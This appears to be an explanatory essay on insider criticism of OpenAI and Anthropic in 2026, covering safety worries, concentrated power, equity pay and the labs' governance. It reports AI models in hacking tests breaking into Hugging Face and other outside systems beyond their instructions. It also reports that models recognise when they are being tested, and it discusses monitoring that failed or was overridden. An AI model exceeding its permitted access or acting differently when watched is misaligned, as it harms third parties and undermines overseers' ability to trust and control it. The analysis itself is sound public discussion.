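# Why AI insiders criticise the leading labs: safety, concentrated power and market competition

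## Who the insiders are and what divides them

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lead the AI industry, and many of the people who most distrust them work in it. Both are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models, as are Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others. Their insider critics include current and former lab employees, as well as rival executives, startup founders, investors and AI researchers whose work depends closely on the labs. These critics often have different reasons for opposing the two companies.

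The differences became public in the last two weeks of July 2026. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A letter dated 24 July defended open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies backing it, including Nvidia and Amazon. On 28 July lab staff petitioned the US government to help build the means to slow AI development, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported the size of the response a day later. OpenAI eventually signed the open-weights letter and Anthropic did not, but senior people from both companies signed the petition.

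WIRED reporter Maxwell Zeff compared these events in a 30 July newsletter, *Everyone Is Freaking Out About OpenAI and Anthropic's Race for Dominance*, and observed that different groups fear the two labs for different reasons. Some of the labs' own staff think their employers are reckless and may soon build models that current safety methods cannot contain. Venture capitalists, executives and founders worry more about power, and expect OpenAI and Anthropic to set the rules for everyone else much as Apple and Google did. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* found a similar split among chief executives who published plans for AI that month. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta feared concentrated control, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei feared that dangerous capabilities would spread faster than anyone could contain them. Sam Altman of OpenAI was trying to take both sides.

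### Three motives and a test case

Zeff's division is useful but a little coarse, because "power" covers two complaints that can come apart. A founder who pays too much for access to a model has a grievance about the market, and a price cut might settle it. Someone who objects to a handful of executives deciding what the technology may do would be no happier after the price cut. So it helps to separate three motives:

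- The safety motive is distrust of a lab because its systems may cause grave harm or escape human control.
- The power motive is distrust of a lab because a few people would hold great authority over others without being answerable to them.
- The competition motive is distrust of a lab because it may shut out rivals or dictate terms to customers and suppliers.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), the company judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, reports that the company added about 150 more organisations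 and that the first partners had found over 10,000 serious security flaws.

A critic with the safety motive would mostly approve of withholding a model from customers, because fewer people then hold a dangerous tool and defenders can patch their software first. But withholding a model doesn't change how it behaves inside the lab, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. For someone worried about control, the important decision comes earlier, at training or at the first internal test. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises Axios reporting that lab staff were debating this by November 2026, with options ranging from keeping future models for internal use only to not training them at all.

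The same decision looks worse to critics who worry about concentrated power, even those who fully accept Anthropic's risk assessment, because a private company chose who would get a strategically important tool. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (Stimson Center, 2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but warns that a less scrupulous company could exploit the precedent. An accountable decision-maker would satisfy these critics, though it isn't obvious that the US government qualifies. The Stimson Center is nearly as uneasy about federal agencies, which placed export controls on the Mythos family of models in June, after a public clash with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

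A critic concerned about competition would object first to who gets access. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon could use Mythos to make their products more secure while smaller competitors could not, and a lab that withholds a model from the public can still use it to improve its own products. Equal access on published terms would answer this complaint, as would withholding the model from everyone, including the lab's own product teams. A safety critic could welcome only the second remedy.

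Anthropic's next step shows that it can be hard for outsiders to tell which concern lies behind a restriction. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that passed risky requests to a weaker model. Users were told of the switch if their requests touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, but not if they looked like distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. AI researchers objected that Anthropic was misleading its users and hobbling open research, and the company apologised and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center. A critic concerned about competition sees a lab quietly protecting itself from cheaper imitators, but the facts also fit Anthropic's stated safety reason for policing distillation, which is that the practice helps authoritarian governments build powerful models.

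### What insiders can see, and what they stand to gain

Current staff see the most and see it first. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to the company's own agents, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The public learned of the Hugging Face break-in in July and of the earlier alert only on 26 August, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered OpenAI's technical report. But some staff see much less than others. The first-day list of petition signatories preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but also a recruiter and an account executive, whose jobs offer little view of an unreleased model. Of the 1,134 people on that list, 267 stayed anonymous, even though the petition asked no company to slow down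 and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it. Staff who speak against an employer risk their jobs and part of their pay, and they gain when the employer does well.

Former staff can speak more freely, within limits. In a June 2024 letter quoted by The Hill, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that, while government oversight was lacking, people like them were "among the few people who can hold" the companies "accountable to the public", but that broad confidentiality agreements got in the way. Former staff also know the labs only as they were when they left, a serious handicap when labs replace their best models every few months. Some keep shares in their old employer, and some go to work for its competitors. John Schulman, the first name on the 2026 petition, co-founded OpenAI, later worked at Anthropic and is now chief scientist of Thinking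 Machines, a rival AI startup.

Rival executives know what a frontier model costs to train and can judge a competitor's technical claims better than most outsiders, but they can't see its internal tests. They profit from almost anything that slows the leaders. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, and Meta closing the gap in August 2026. Both would have benefited a good deal from a loss of confidence in the top two at that point. Zeff noted that Zuckerberg was calling for widely shared AI just after Meta had stopped giving away its own best models. Customers, including startups that build their products on a lab's model, see less than rival executives do. They see prices, outages and changes of terms, but usually not the reasons for them, and they want cheap, dependable access. In June 2026 they lost Fable 5 for several weeks because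 Anthropic withdrew it to comply with the export controls.

Large investors see accounts and forecasts that other outsiders do not. They gain when their stake rises in value, and they often have other interests too. Fortune (2026) surveyed Anthropic's biggest shareholders before its stock-market listing and put Google's stake at roughly 14% and Amazon's, based on estimates, in the mid-to-high teens. Amazon also rents computing power to Anthropic, received Mythos through Glasswing, sells its own AI models and signed the open-weights letter. According to the Stimson Center, Amazon alerted White House officials to a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, on the day the government imposed the controls. Amazon may simply have thought the flaw was dangerous, but its commercial interests could also have given it reasons to report it.

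Academics usually have the least access to unreleased systems. They work from published papers, public models and whatever access a lab grants. They have a smaller financial stake in any one company, but they still benefit from access, grants and attention, and the labs recruit from universities. A few outside groups have more access. OpenAI engaged METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI models, to assess how its models behaved in the Hugging Face incident. Most calls for a slowdown once came from academics and other outsiders. By the end of July 2026, lab co-founders and chief scientists were increasingly making them, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

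### Pay in shares

Labs pay their staff partly in cash and partly in equity, mainly as options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the award, so it has value only if the share rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself. Both vest, or become the employee's own, typically in stages over about four years, and someone who leaves early forfeits whatever has not vested. Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because staff generally have to wait for a sale that the company arranges or permits. A stock market listing gives them a public market in which to sell.

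Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) valued the options and stock units in the final prospectus at that price and divided the total by about 5,300 employees, which gives $43.9 million each. This overstates what employees have in hand, because it ignores the price that option holders must pay for their shares and counts awards that have not vested. The average also hides the gap between early employees and recent ones. OpenAI has not yet listed, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report in August that the company was looking at a listing in 2027. Muppidi's *OpenAI's Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay had grown more than fivefold in a year to $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue.

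These sums reflect a scarcity of people who have trained a frontier model, since only a handful of companies own enough computing power to learn on and much of the craft is unpublished. When Meta hired away a group of OpenAI's researchers, OpenAI signalled that it would raise pay for some of those who stayed. Scarcity also gives top researchers leverage over their employers that most workers lack.

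Owning shares probably discourages staff from speaking out to some extent. An employee with unvested shares loses money by resigning, and every shareholder loses money if a criticism damages the company. But someone with tens of millions of dollars in shares that they can sell is also far freer to resign than the usual whistleblower. Anthropic's leaders appear to worry that staff will put money before mission, and Fore (2026) reported that the subject had come up in the company's job interviews. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, also sets out a separate class of employee share that carries votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits.

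### Motive and claim

Whether an insider's claim is true doesn't depend on their motive for making it. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the labs fear their competitors, and that their warnings make a convenient case for a truce at home and protection from China. Even if that is entirely right, OpenAI's models still escaped a test environment, and much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which had commercial reasons to play the episode down. Sincere insiders can also be wrong. Employees told Axios in November that their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and they may believe this and be mistaken. Wright (2026) summarised their interviews in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*.

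Motive matters more when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Outsiders can check a share register but not an anonymous employee's description of a secret model, so it is reasonable to ask what the employee gains, and to give extra weight to testimony that costs the speaker money. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded from the break-in that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." He wanted defenders everywhere to have broad access to AI, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models openly. This commercial interest is a good reason to ask for his full argument, but a poor reason to reject it.

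### Chronology, 2020 to 2026

- **2020–2021:** Seven employees leave OpenAI and found Anthropic, out of concern, in Wright's account, that OpenAI's leaders were putting market share before safety.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days; Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) traces the fight to disagreements over safety.
- **June 2024:** Thirteen current and former lab employees publish their letter on confidentiality agreements.
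- **October 2025:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence; the Center for AI Safety counts over 50,000 signatories.
- **Early 2026:** Anthropic refuses to remove guardrails for the Pentagon, which labels it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.
- **Early 2026:** Employees of two rival companies back limits on military AI, the subject of TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.
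- **April 2026:** Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public.
- **June 2026:** US export controls lead Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach; the open-weights letter and the staff petition follow within a week.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for industry-wide pacing, a deliberate limit on the speed of frontier development, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes a rare moment of agreement among the labs; President Trump calls the idea of a slowdown a hoax.
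- **October 2026:** Anthropic files to go public, with a share structure that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects to leave the founders largely in charge indefinitely.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares, and days later Axios reports that staff at both leading labs fear their own unreleased models.

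## The safety case against the leading labs

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. He complained that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). His thread on X had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026).

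Coxon revealed no hidden accident and no secret model. What he posted was an argument, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems more capable than people at almost everything may arrive within a few years.
2. Nobody has a reliable way to align such systems, that is, to make them reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.
3. The leading labs know this.
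4. They carry on because they expect their rivals to carry on.
5. They are therefore acting irresponsibly.

The premises of Coxon's argument are factual claims, and several current Anthropic employees have publicly accepted most of them. They disagree with Coxon mainly about what a responsible person should do in response.

### How capable, and how soon

Coxon expects "superhuman systems that can hack anything" before long, and thinks that even the people building them underestimate what they will do. He worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better ones. If models take over that work, each generation could arrive before anyone has properly checked the last.

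The pace of AI progress in 2026 gives Coxon some support. On the day he posted, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models. Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* reports that OpenAI also told them it had begun training a model on 28 August that was significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable public model. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can often check it. Most human work gives slower and less clear feedback. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that some researchers put the danger at effectively zero, because they don't think the field is heading for the leap in ability that Coxon describes.

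The rest of Coxon's argument is worth taking seriously even if there is only a modest chance that such systems arrive within a few years, because the possible harm is human extinction.

### Alignment and the break-ins of 2026

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, replied to Coxon with his own thread, written in a personal capacity. Marks wrote that developers can't program an AI model to behave as they would like, as they can with ordinary software. Instead, they train it, see how it behaves and train it again. In his view, this lets them "nudge" a model towards better behaviour but gives them no dependable way to control what it will do.

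Labs judge a model largely by its behaviour in tests, but Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that current models know when someone is testing them and think about it. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. This problem probably grows with capability, since more capable models should be better at recognising tests.

Marks and Coxon also both pointed to that summer's incidents, of which the Hugging Face break-in was one. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and that the two companies made their announcements about a week apart. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

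These incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. The labs wanted the models to attack something, but only inside a closed environment, and the models went further than anyone had asked. An AI system can do harm without a hostile purpose, and a model that pursues its task by means its developers never intended has failed at alignment in the ordinary sense of the word, whatever led it to do so. A sceptic can still fairly describe the incidents as a failure of containment, on the view that the models had no hostile purpose and better engineering would have kept them in.

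The break-ins are good evidence that today's models sometimes exceed their instructions and that containment sometimes fails, but much weaker evidence that a far more capable system would permanently escape human control. That claim depends more on the lack of any dependable method for controlling such a system, a gap that people on both sides of Coxon's resignation acknowledge.

Executives at both labs read the same trend more optimistically. According to Nolan, they argue that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. They accept that the consequences can be more severe when such a model doesn't follow them. The trend is reassuring only if failures become rarer faster than they become more severe. If failures became ten times rarer but a hundred times more harmful, the expected harm would rise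 tenfold.

### What the labs' own staff believe

Coxon's claim that the labs know the danger is the best supported part of his case. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. A third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

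Newport, a critic of the labs, found these replies more shocking than the resignation. Former employees had given similar warnings for years, but this time the person in charge of the relevant research agreed with one while still in the job.

But the agreement between Hubinger, Marks and Benton is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because they work for the same company on related problems, and a safety team at Anthropic probably attracts people who already take the risk of extinction seriously. Lichtenberg compares the growth of Coxon's audience to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep meeting it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience adds no evidence.

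Marketing may explain some of what executives say on stage, but it fits Coxon's and Hubinger's statements badly. Huamani reported that some sceptics suspect the warnings are marketing, because talk of extinction makes the labs' products look all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt, and he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Hubinger admitted in his reply that his company lacked a plan for its central technical problem, which is a poor advertisement for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

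### What a 10% estimate is worth

Hubinger's figure is a personal probability, which expresses how strongly someone believes something. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's probabilities by seeing whether it rained on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain. There is no such record for human extinction, so nobody can show from past results that Hubinger is better at estimating it than someone who says 1%. As The Next Web put it, such numbers are not measurements, and Hubinger's was not a company forecast either.

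Hubinger sees more of the problem than almost anyone outside the labs, and his 10% estimate still suggests that he doesn't regard extinction as a remote possibility. Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year. Someone who believes that and keeps working at a frontier lab owes the public an explanation, even if the number turns out to be far too high.

Other estimates fall in a similar range, but they often describe different events. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, at 10% to 20%. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Nolan recounts that the typical answer rose to 10% when the question was specifically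 about people losing control of advanced AI.

Those two answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could bring about such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The wording of the question seems to have changed the typical answer by a factor of two, which suggests that respondents had no firm number in mind. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and opinion may have shifted a good deal since. It shows that serious concern extended beyond the labs, but not whether 1%, 5% or 10% is right.

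Coxon's argument doesn't depend much on which estimate of the risk is used. Few people would let a private company run a 1% risk of killing everyone without asking permission, so a critic who wants to rebut the argument with numbers needs good reasons for a figure very close to zero.

### Two charges against two companies

Coxon accused the two labs of different faults. He wrote that many staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no one else will act responsibly. The difference resembles the legal distinction between negligence, which is failing to notice a risk one should have noticed, and recklessness, which is knowingly taking a risk.

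The charge against OpenAI is hard to test. Coxon worked there and could observe colleagues' attitudes, but "many" is vague in a company of that size. OpenAI's head of research published his own concerns that same week, according to Forlini, and its chief scientist had signed the July petition on slowing AI development. The leadership therefore seems to understand the danger. Coxon could still be right about the wider staff, which would mean that people who understand the danger are directing the work of many who don't.

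Coxon's criticism of Anthropic concerns its future conduct. He said a company under pressure to race will have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He had joined Anthropic partly because it had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His account is limited evidence, because he was there for only four months and a pretraining researcher doesn't see every safety decision. It still carries some weight, because it weakens his own case and he had no obvious reason to offer it.

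Coxon mainly objects to Anthropic's decision to enter the race, and he would object even if the company had followed all its procedures. He called the decision a "hubristic gamble", and argued that trying to solve alignment at speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". This puts the burden of proof on the lab. Ordinary businesses don't bear this burden when they launch a product, but they don't usually expect the product to endanger everyone.

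Forlini's complaint that Coxon never explains what anyone should do about the danger is only partly fair. Coxon wrote that warning shots like the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American labs more viable, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He didn't explain who would enforce such a ban or what would end it, which are probably the hardest parts.

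### "Better us than a careless rival"

Anthropic gave no corporate response to the resignation, The Next Web reported, but its general answer to people like Coxon is well known, and many of its staff sincerely believe it. Several companies have the money and skill to build very powerful AI. If the most careful one withdrew, the others would continue, and the most capable systems would come from people who worry less about the risks. The careful company would also lose most of its influence over rivals and governments, as well as its access to frontier models, which much safety research needs. On this view, resigning on principle leaves the danger unchanged, with fewer people working to reduce it.

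Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is not acting only to win. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, and Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of powerful models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The company said in the summer that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, often a severe critic, credits it with bold and sometimes costly stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he still considers that culture inadequate.

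Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chance of disaster is 20% if careless labs lead and 10% if a careful one does. Joining the race then halves the risk, and Hubinger can believe the risk is 10% and still think it right to stay. But suppose the labs could also agree to slow down, which would cut the risk to 3%. Joining the race would still be better than letting careless labs lead, but it would be a poor choice overall if it made that agreement less likely. This possibility is why Coxon demands confidence that no better path exists.

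The defence therefore holds only if the careful lab is in fact careful and remains so. The evidence is mixed. Coxon saw no compromise, but Anthropic's own models entered outside systems too. The Next Web also reports that in February 2026 the company abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set itself for handling increasingly dangerous models. A critic will see this as competition weakening a promise, as Coxon predicts. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a promise binding only one lab does little good if the others overtake that lab. That answer has some force, but it would excuse dropping almost any safety measure that rivals decline to match.

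Even a careful lab may not be careful enough. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic looks very good if the problem mostly calls for competent people who care about safety, but that things look grim for everyone if it is much harder than that. Disagreement about the problem's difficulty is probably the most important in the dispute. If existing methods would work when applied diligently, it matters a great deal which company applies them, but if nobody's methods would work on a superintelligence, a careful company would reach the same disaster as a careless one. A plan may yet appear, but Hubinger's admission that there is none now makes it hard to be confident that diligence will be enough.

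The argument is also too easy for every lab in the race to make. Marks wrote that developers continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible developers are racing them. Any lab can believe this about the others, but they can't all be the most responsible one. Coxon said the mood at Anthropic sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" and helped to justify pushing ahead. Developers benefit from thinking badly of their rivals, so they should probably check that belief more carefully than usual.

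The claim that no alternative exists has weakened since Coxon resigned. By early October Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down and Altman had backed the idea, so the heads of both companies had publicly favoured an alternative to an unrestrained race. This supports Coxon's argument that better paths were available. It also helps the labs' defence a little because, unlike a researcher who has left the industry, a chief executive with a leading model can propose a slowdown and expect competitors to respond.

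If Anthropic's staff are right about their rivals, their decision to stay is defensible and Coxon's charge of recklessness is too strong. Even then, they might have no good answer to his remark that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

### Robinson and the culture of trial and error

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, argued in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026 that the company is careless, a criticism that does not depend on any forecast of superintelligence. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he had repeatedly seen the company's preparations up close.

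Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He argued that a company that works this way will inevitably have failures, and that the stakes of each failure grow as the technology becomes more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that his example was OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said the company was sprinting "from one launch to the next" and not taking enough care. A week later he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that OpenAI's "culture is broken".

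If each launch carried a 5% chance of a serious failure, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one serious failure in twelve launches would be 46%. The 5% is an invented figure, but repeating any risk raises the chance of at least one failure. Small failures are tolerable for the sake of fast progress, but a company whose products keep getting more powerful can't assume its failures will stay small.

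Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in May 2024 after what he called a long disagreement with the leadership over priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* that OpenAI then dissolved Superalignment, the team Leike led with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and folded it into its other research.

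Leike's most concrete complaint was about computing power. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to Superalignment, according to Lawfare, but Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute" to do crucial research. Fortune (2024) reported that by August Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, was saying that resignations had decimated the company's safety researchers. But Sutskever, who left a few days before Leike, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. All this is more than two years old and is weak evidence of how OpenAI divides its computing power now. It is relevant because two people with different jobs, more than two years apart, gave similar accounts of a company that puts launches first.

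Robinson wants AI labs to be run more like nuclear power plants, so that no single human mistake can lead to disaster. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Robinson wrote that AI companies don't know how to work like this, "but other people do".

The comparison with plant safety fits some of what went wrong in 2026. OpenAI's on-call staff saw signs of trouble in June and let the evaluation continue. A plant operator would want a rule that stops the work automatically, and a second barrier in case the rule fails. A lab could fix these familiar engineering problems without a new theory of how AI models think.

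Nuclear-style discipline works less well for the models themselves. Labs release a new model every few months and can't fully explain how any of them behaves. Reactor operators run the same design for decades, and engineers understand its physics and can list most of the ways it might fail. Redundancy is also harder to achieve with models, because backups protect a system only if they fail for different reasons. If a lab uses one AI model to monitor another that it trained in much the same way, both may miss the same problem. Nuclear-style discipline would probably have made the summer's break-ins less likely, but it would not supply the plan that Hubinger says is missing.

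OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*, also reports that OpenAI said it would not let models become more capable than it can safely manage. That week OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because it had failed its safety tests. A company that cared only about launches would have been tempted to dismiss the results. Robinson's supporters could reply that a slower process would have caught the problem well before launch week.

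### Does deployment teach safety?

OpenAI also has a more principled defence of trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases systems in stages, watches what happens and uses the lessons to make the next one safer. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz quotes and criticises a 2025 statement in which the company said it used to imagine artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at all mental tasks, arriving in a single jump. A lab could then prepare only by rehearsing for that jump and treating even weak systems with great caution, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, an early language model that it held back for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which offers practice for the next.

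This is a reasonable way to learn about many technologies. Users do things that no tester thought of, and a fault found in a weak system may be easy to fix before a stronger one arrives. OpenAI reports that safety tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour once its models were in use.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the 2025 statement. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That would be a dangerous default, because evidence for a new kind of risk is usually weakest just before the first serious accident.

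Learning from failure works when failures are small, someone notices them quickly, and the next system resembles the last. The Hugging Face incident was small enough to learn from, although OpenAI was slow to recognise it. It is much less certain that the next system will resemble the last. OpenAI's case for gradual learning depends on small steps between generations, but if models begin to do most of the research on their successors, those steps could grow larger and the time to study each generation could shrink.

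Another difficulty is that the 2026 break-ins happened during internal tests. Releasing products in careful stages does not protect the public from a model that gets out before its release.

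## The power case against the leading labs

Critics who worry about concentrated power mainly argue that even perfectly controllable AI is dangerous if a few executives or officials command it. They would still object if the labs answered every point in the safety case. Progress on alignment could make this danger worse, since a model that reliably carries out its owner's intentions will also carry out bad ones.

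This worry predates the disputes of 2026. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem" behind existential risk, according to Goldman (2026) in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

The critics object to power that isn't accountable. Most people tolerate the great authority of central bankers because others can find out what the bankers decided, overrule them by law and eventually replace them. The critics doubt that anyone can do the same to the head of a frontier lab, or to an official who secretly commands a lab's models.

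### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money, it left the nonprofit's board in charge and capped what investors could earn. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company.

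In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to hear their objections in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them (Goldman, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, 2025). They wrote that if the nonprofit agreed to give up its controlling role, that "would fundamentally violate its mission" (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight*, 2025). They also argued that nonprofit control had helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about safety, according to The Decoder. On this account, the company had already benefited from a promise it now wanted to drop. The judge rejected the brief because it made factual claims and didn't help with the legal questions then before the court.

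Less than two weeks after that filing, more than 30 experts, nine of them former OpenAI employees, published an open letter called "Not for Private Gain", asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They warned that the plan would remove key safeguards and endanger OpenAI's founding mission (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI replied that nonprofit oversight would remain and that it needed the new structure to fund its long-term goals (Particle.news, *Former OpenAI Employees Back Musk's Lawsuit Against For-Profit Transition*).

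The letter went to the two attorneys general, who supervise charities and could have blocked the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control. The company completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

| | Before | After October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board governs the company | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
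| Investors' profits | Capped, at 100 times the investment for the earliest backers | No cap |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the caps | About 26% of the shares, and a right to more if their value rises steeply |
| Directors' duty | Mission ahead of profit | Mission balanced against shareholders' interests, except on safety and security, where only the mission counts |

The former employees therefore got the main thing they had asked for, at least formally. The nonprofit's safety committee also kept its authority to halt a release. But nearly all the same people sat on both boards when the change took effect, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

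The nonprofit's formal control had also failed the only time it was seriously tested. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and the board gave way within days. This is a reason to doubt that the Foundation would overrule management in a future crisis.

OpenAI's best argument is that frontier AI costs tens of billions of dollars, and a nonprofit that couldn't raise the money would keep firm control of a lab that no longer mattered. This largely explains why the profit caps ended, because investors on that scale want ordinary shares, but not why the two boards needed to overlap so much.

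### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

The attorneys general were useful to OpenAI's critics because they were outside the company and wanted nothing from it. The federal government, however, wants to use the labs' models.

Anthropic let the US military use Claude but prohibited two uses by contract, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, drawing on the court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such language, and Anthropic refused on 26 February.

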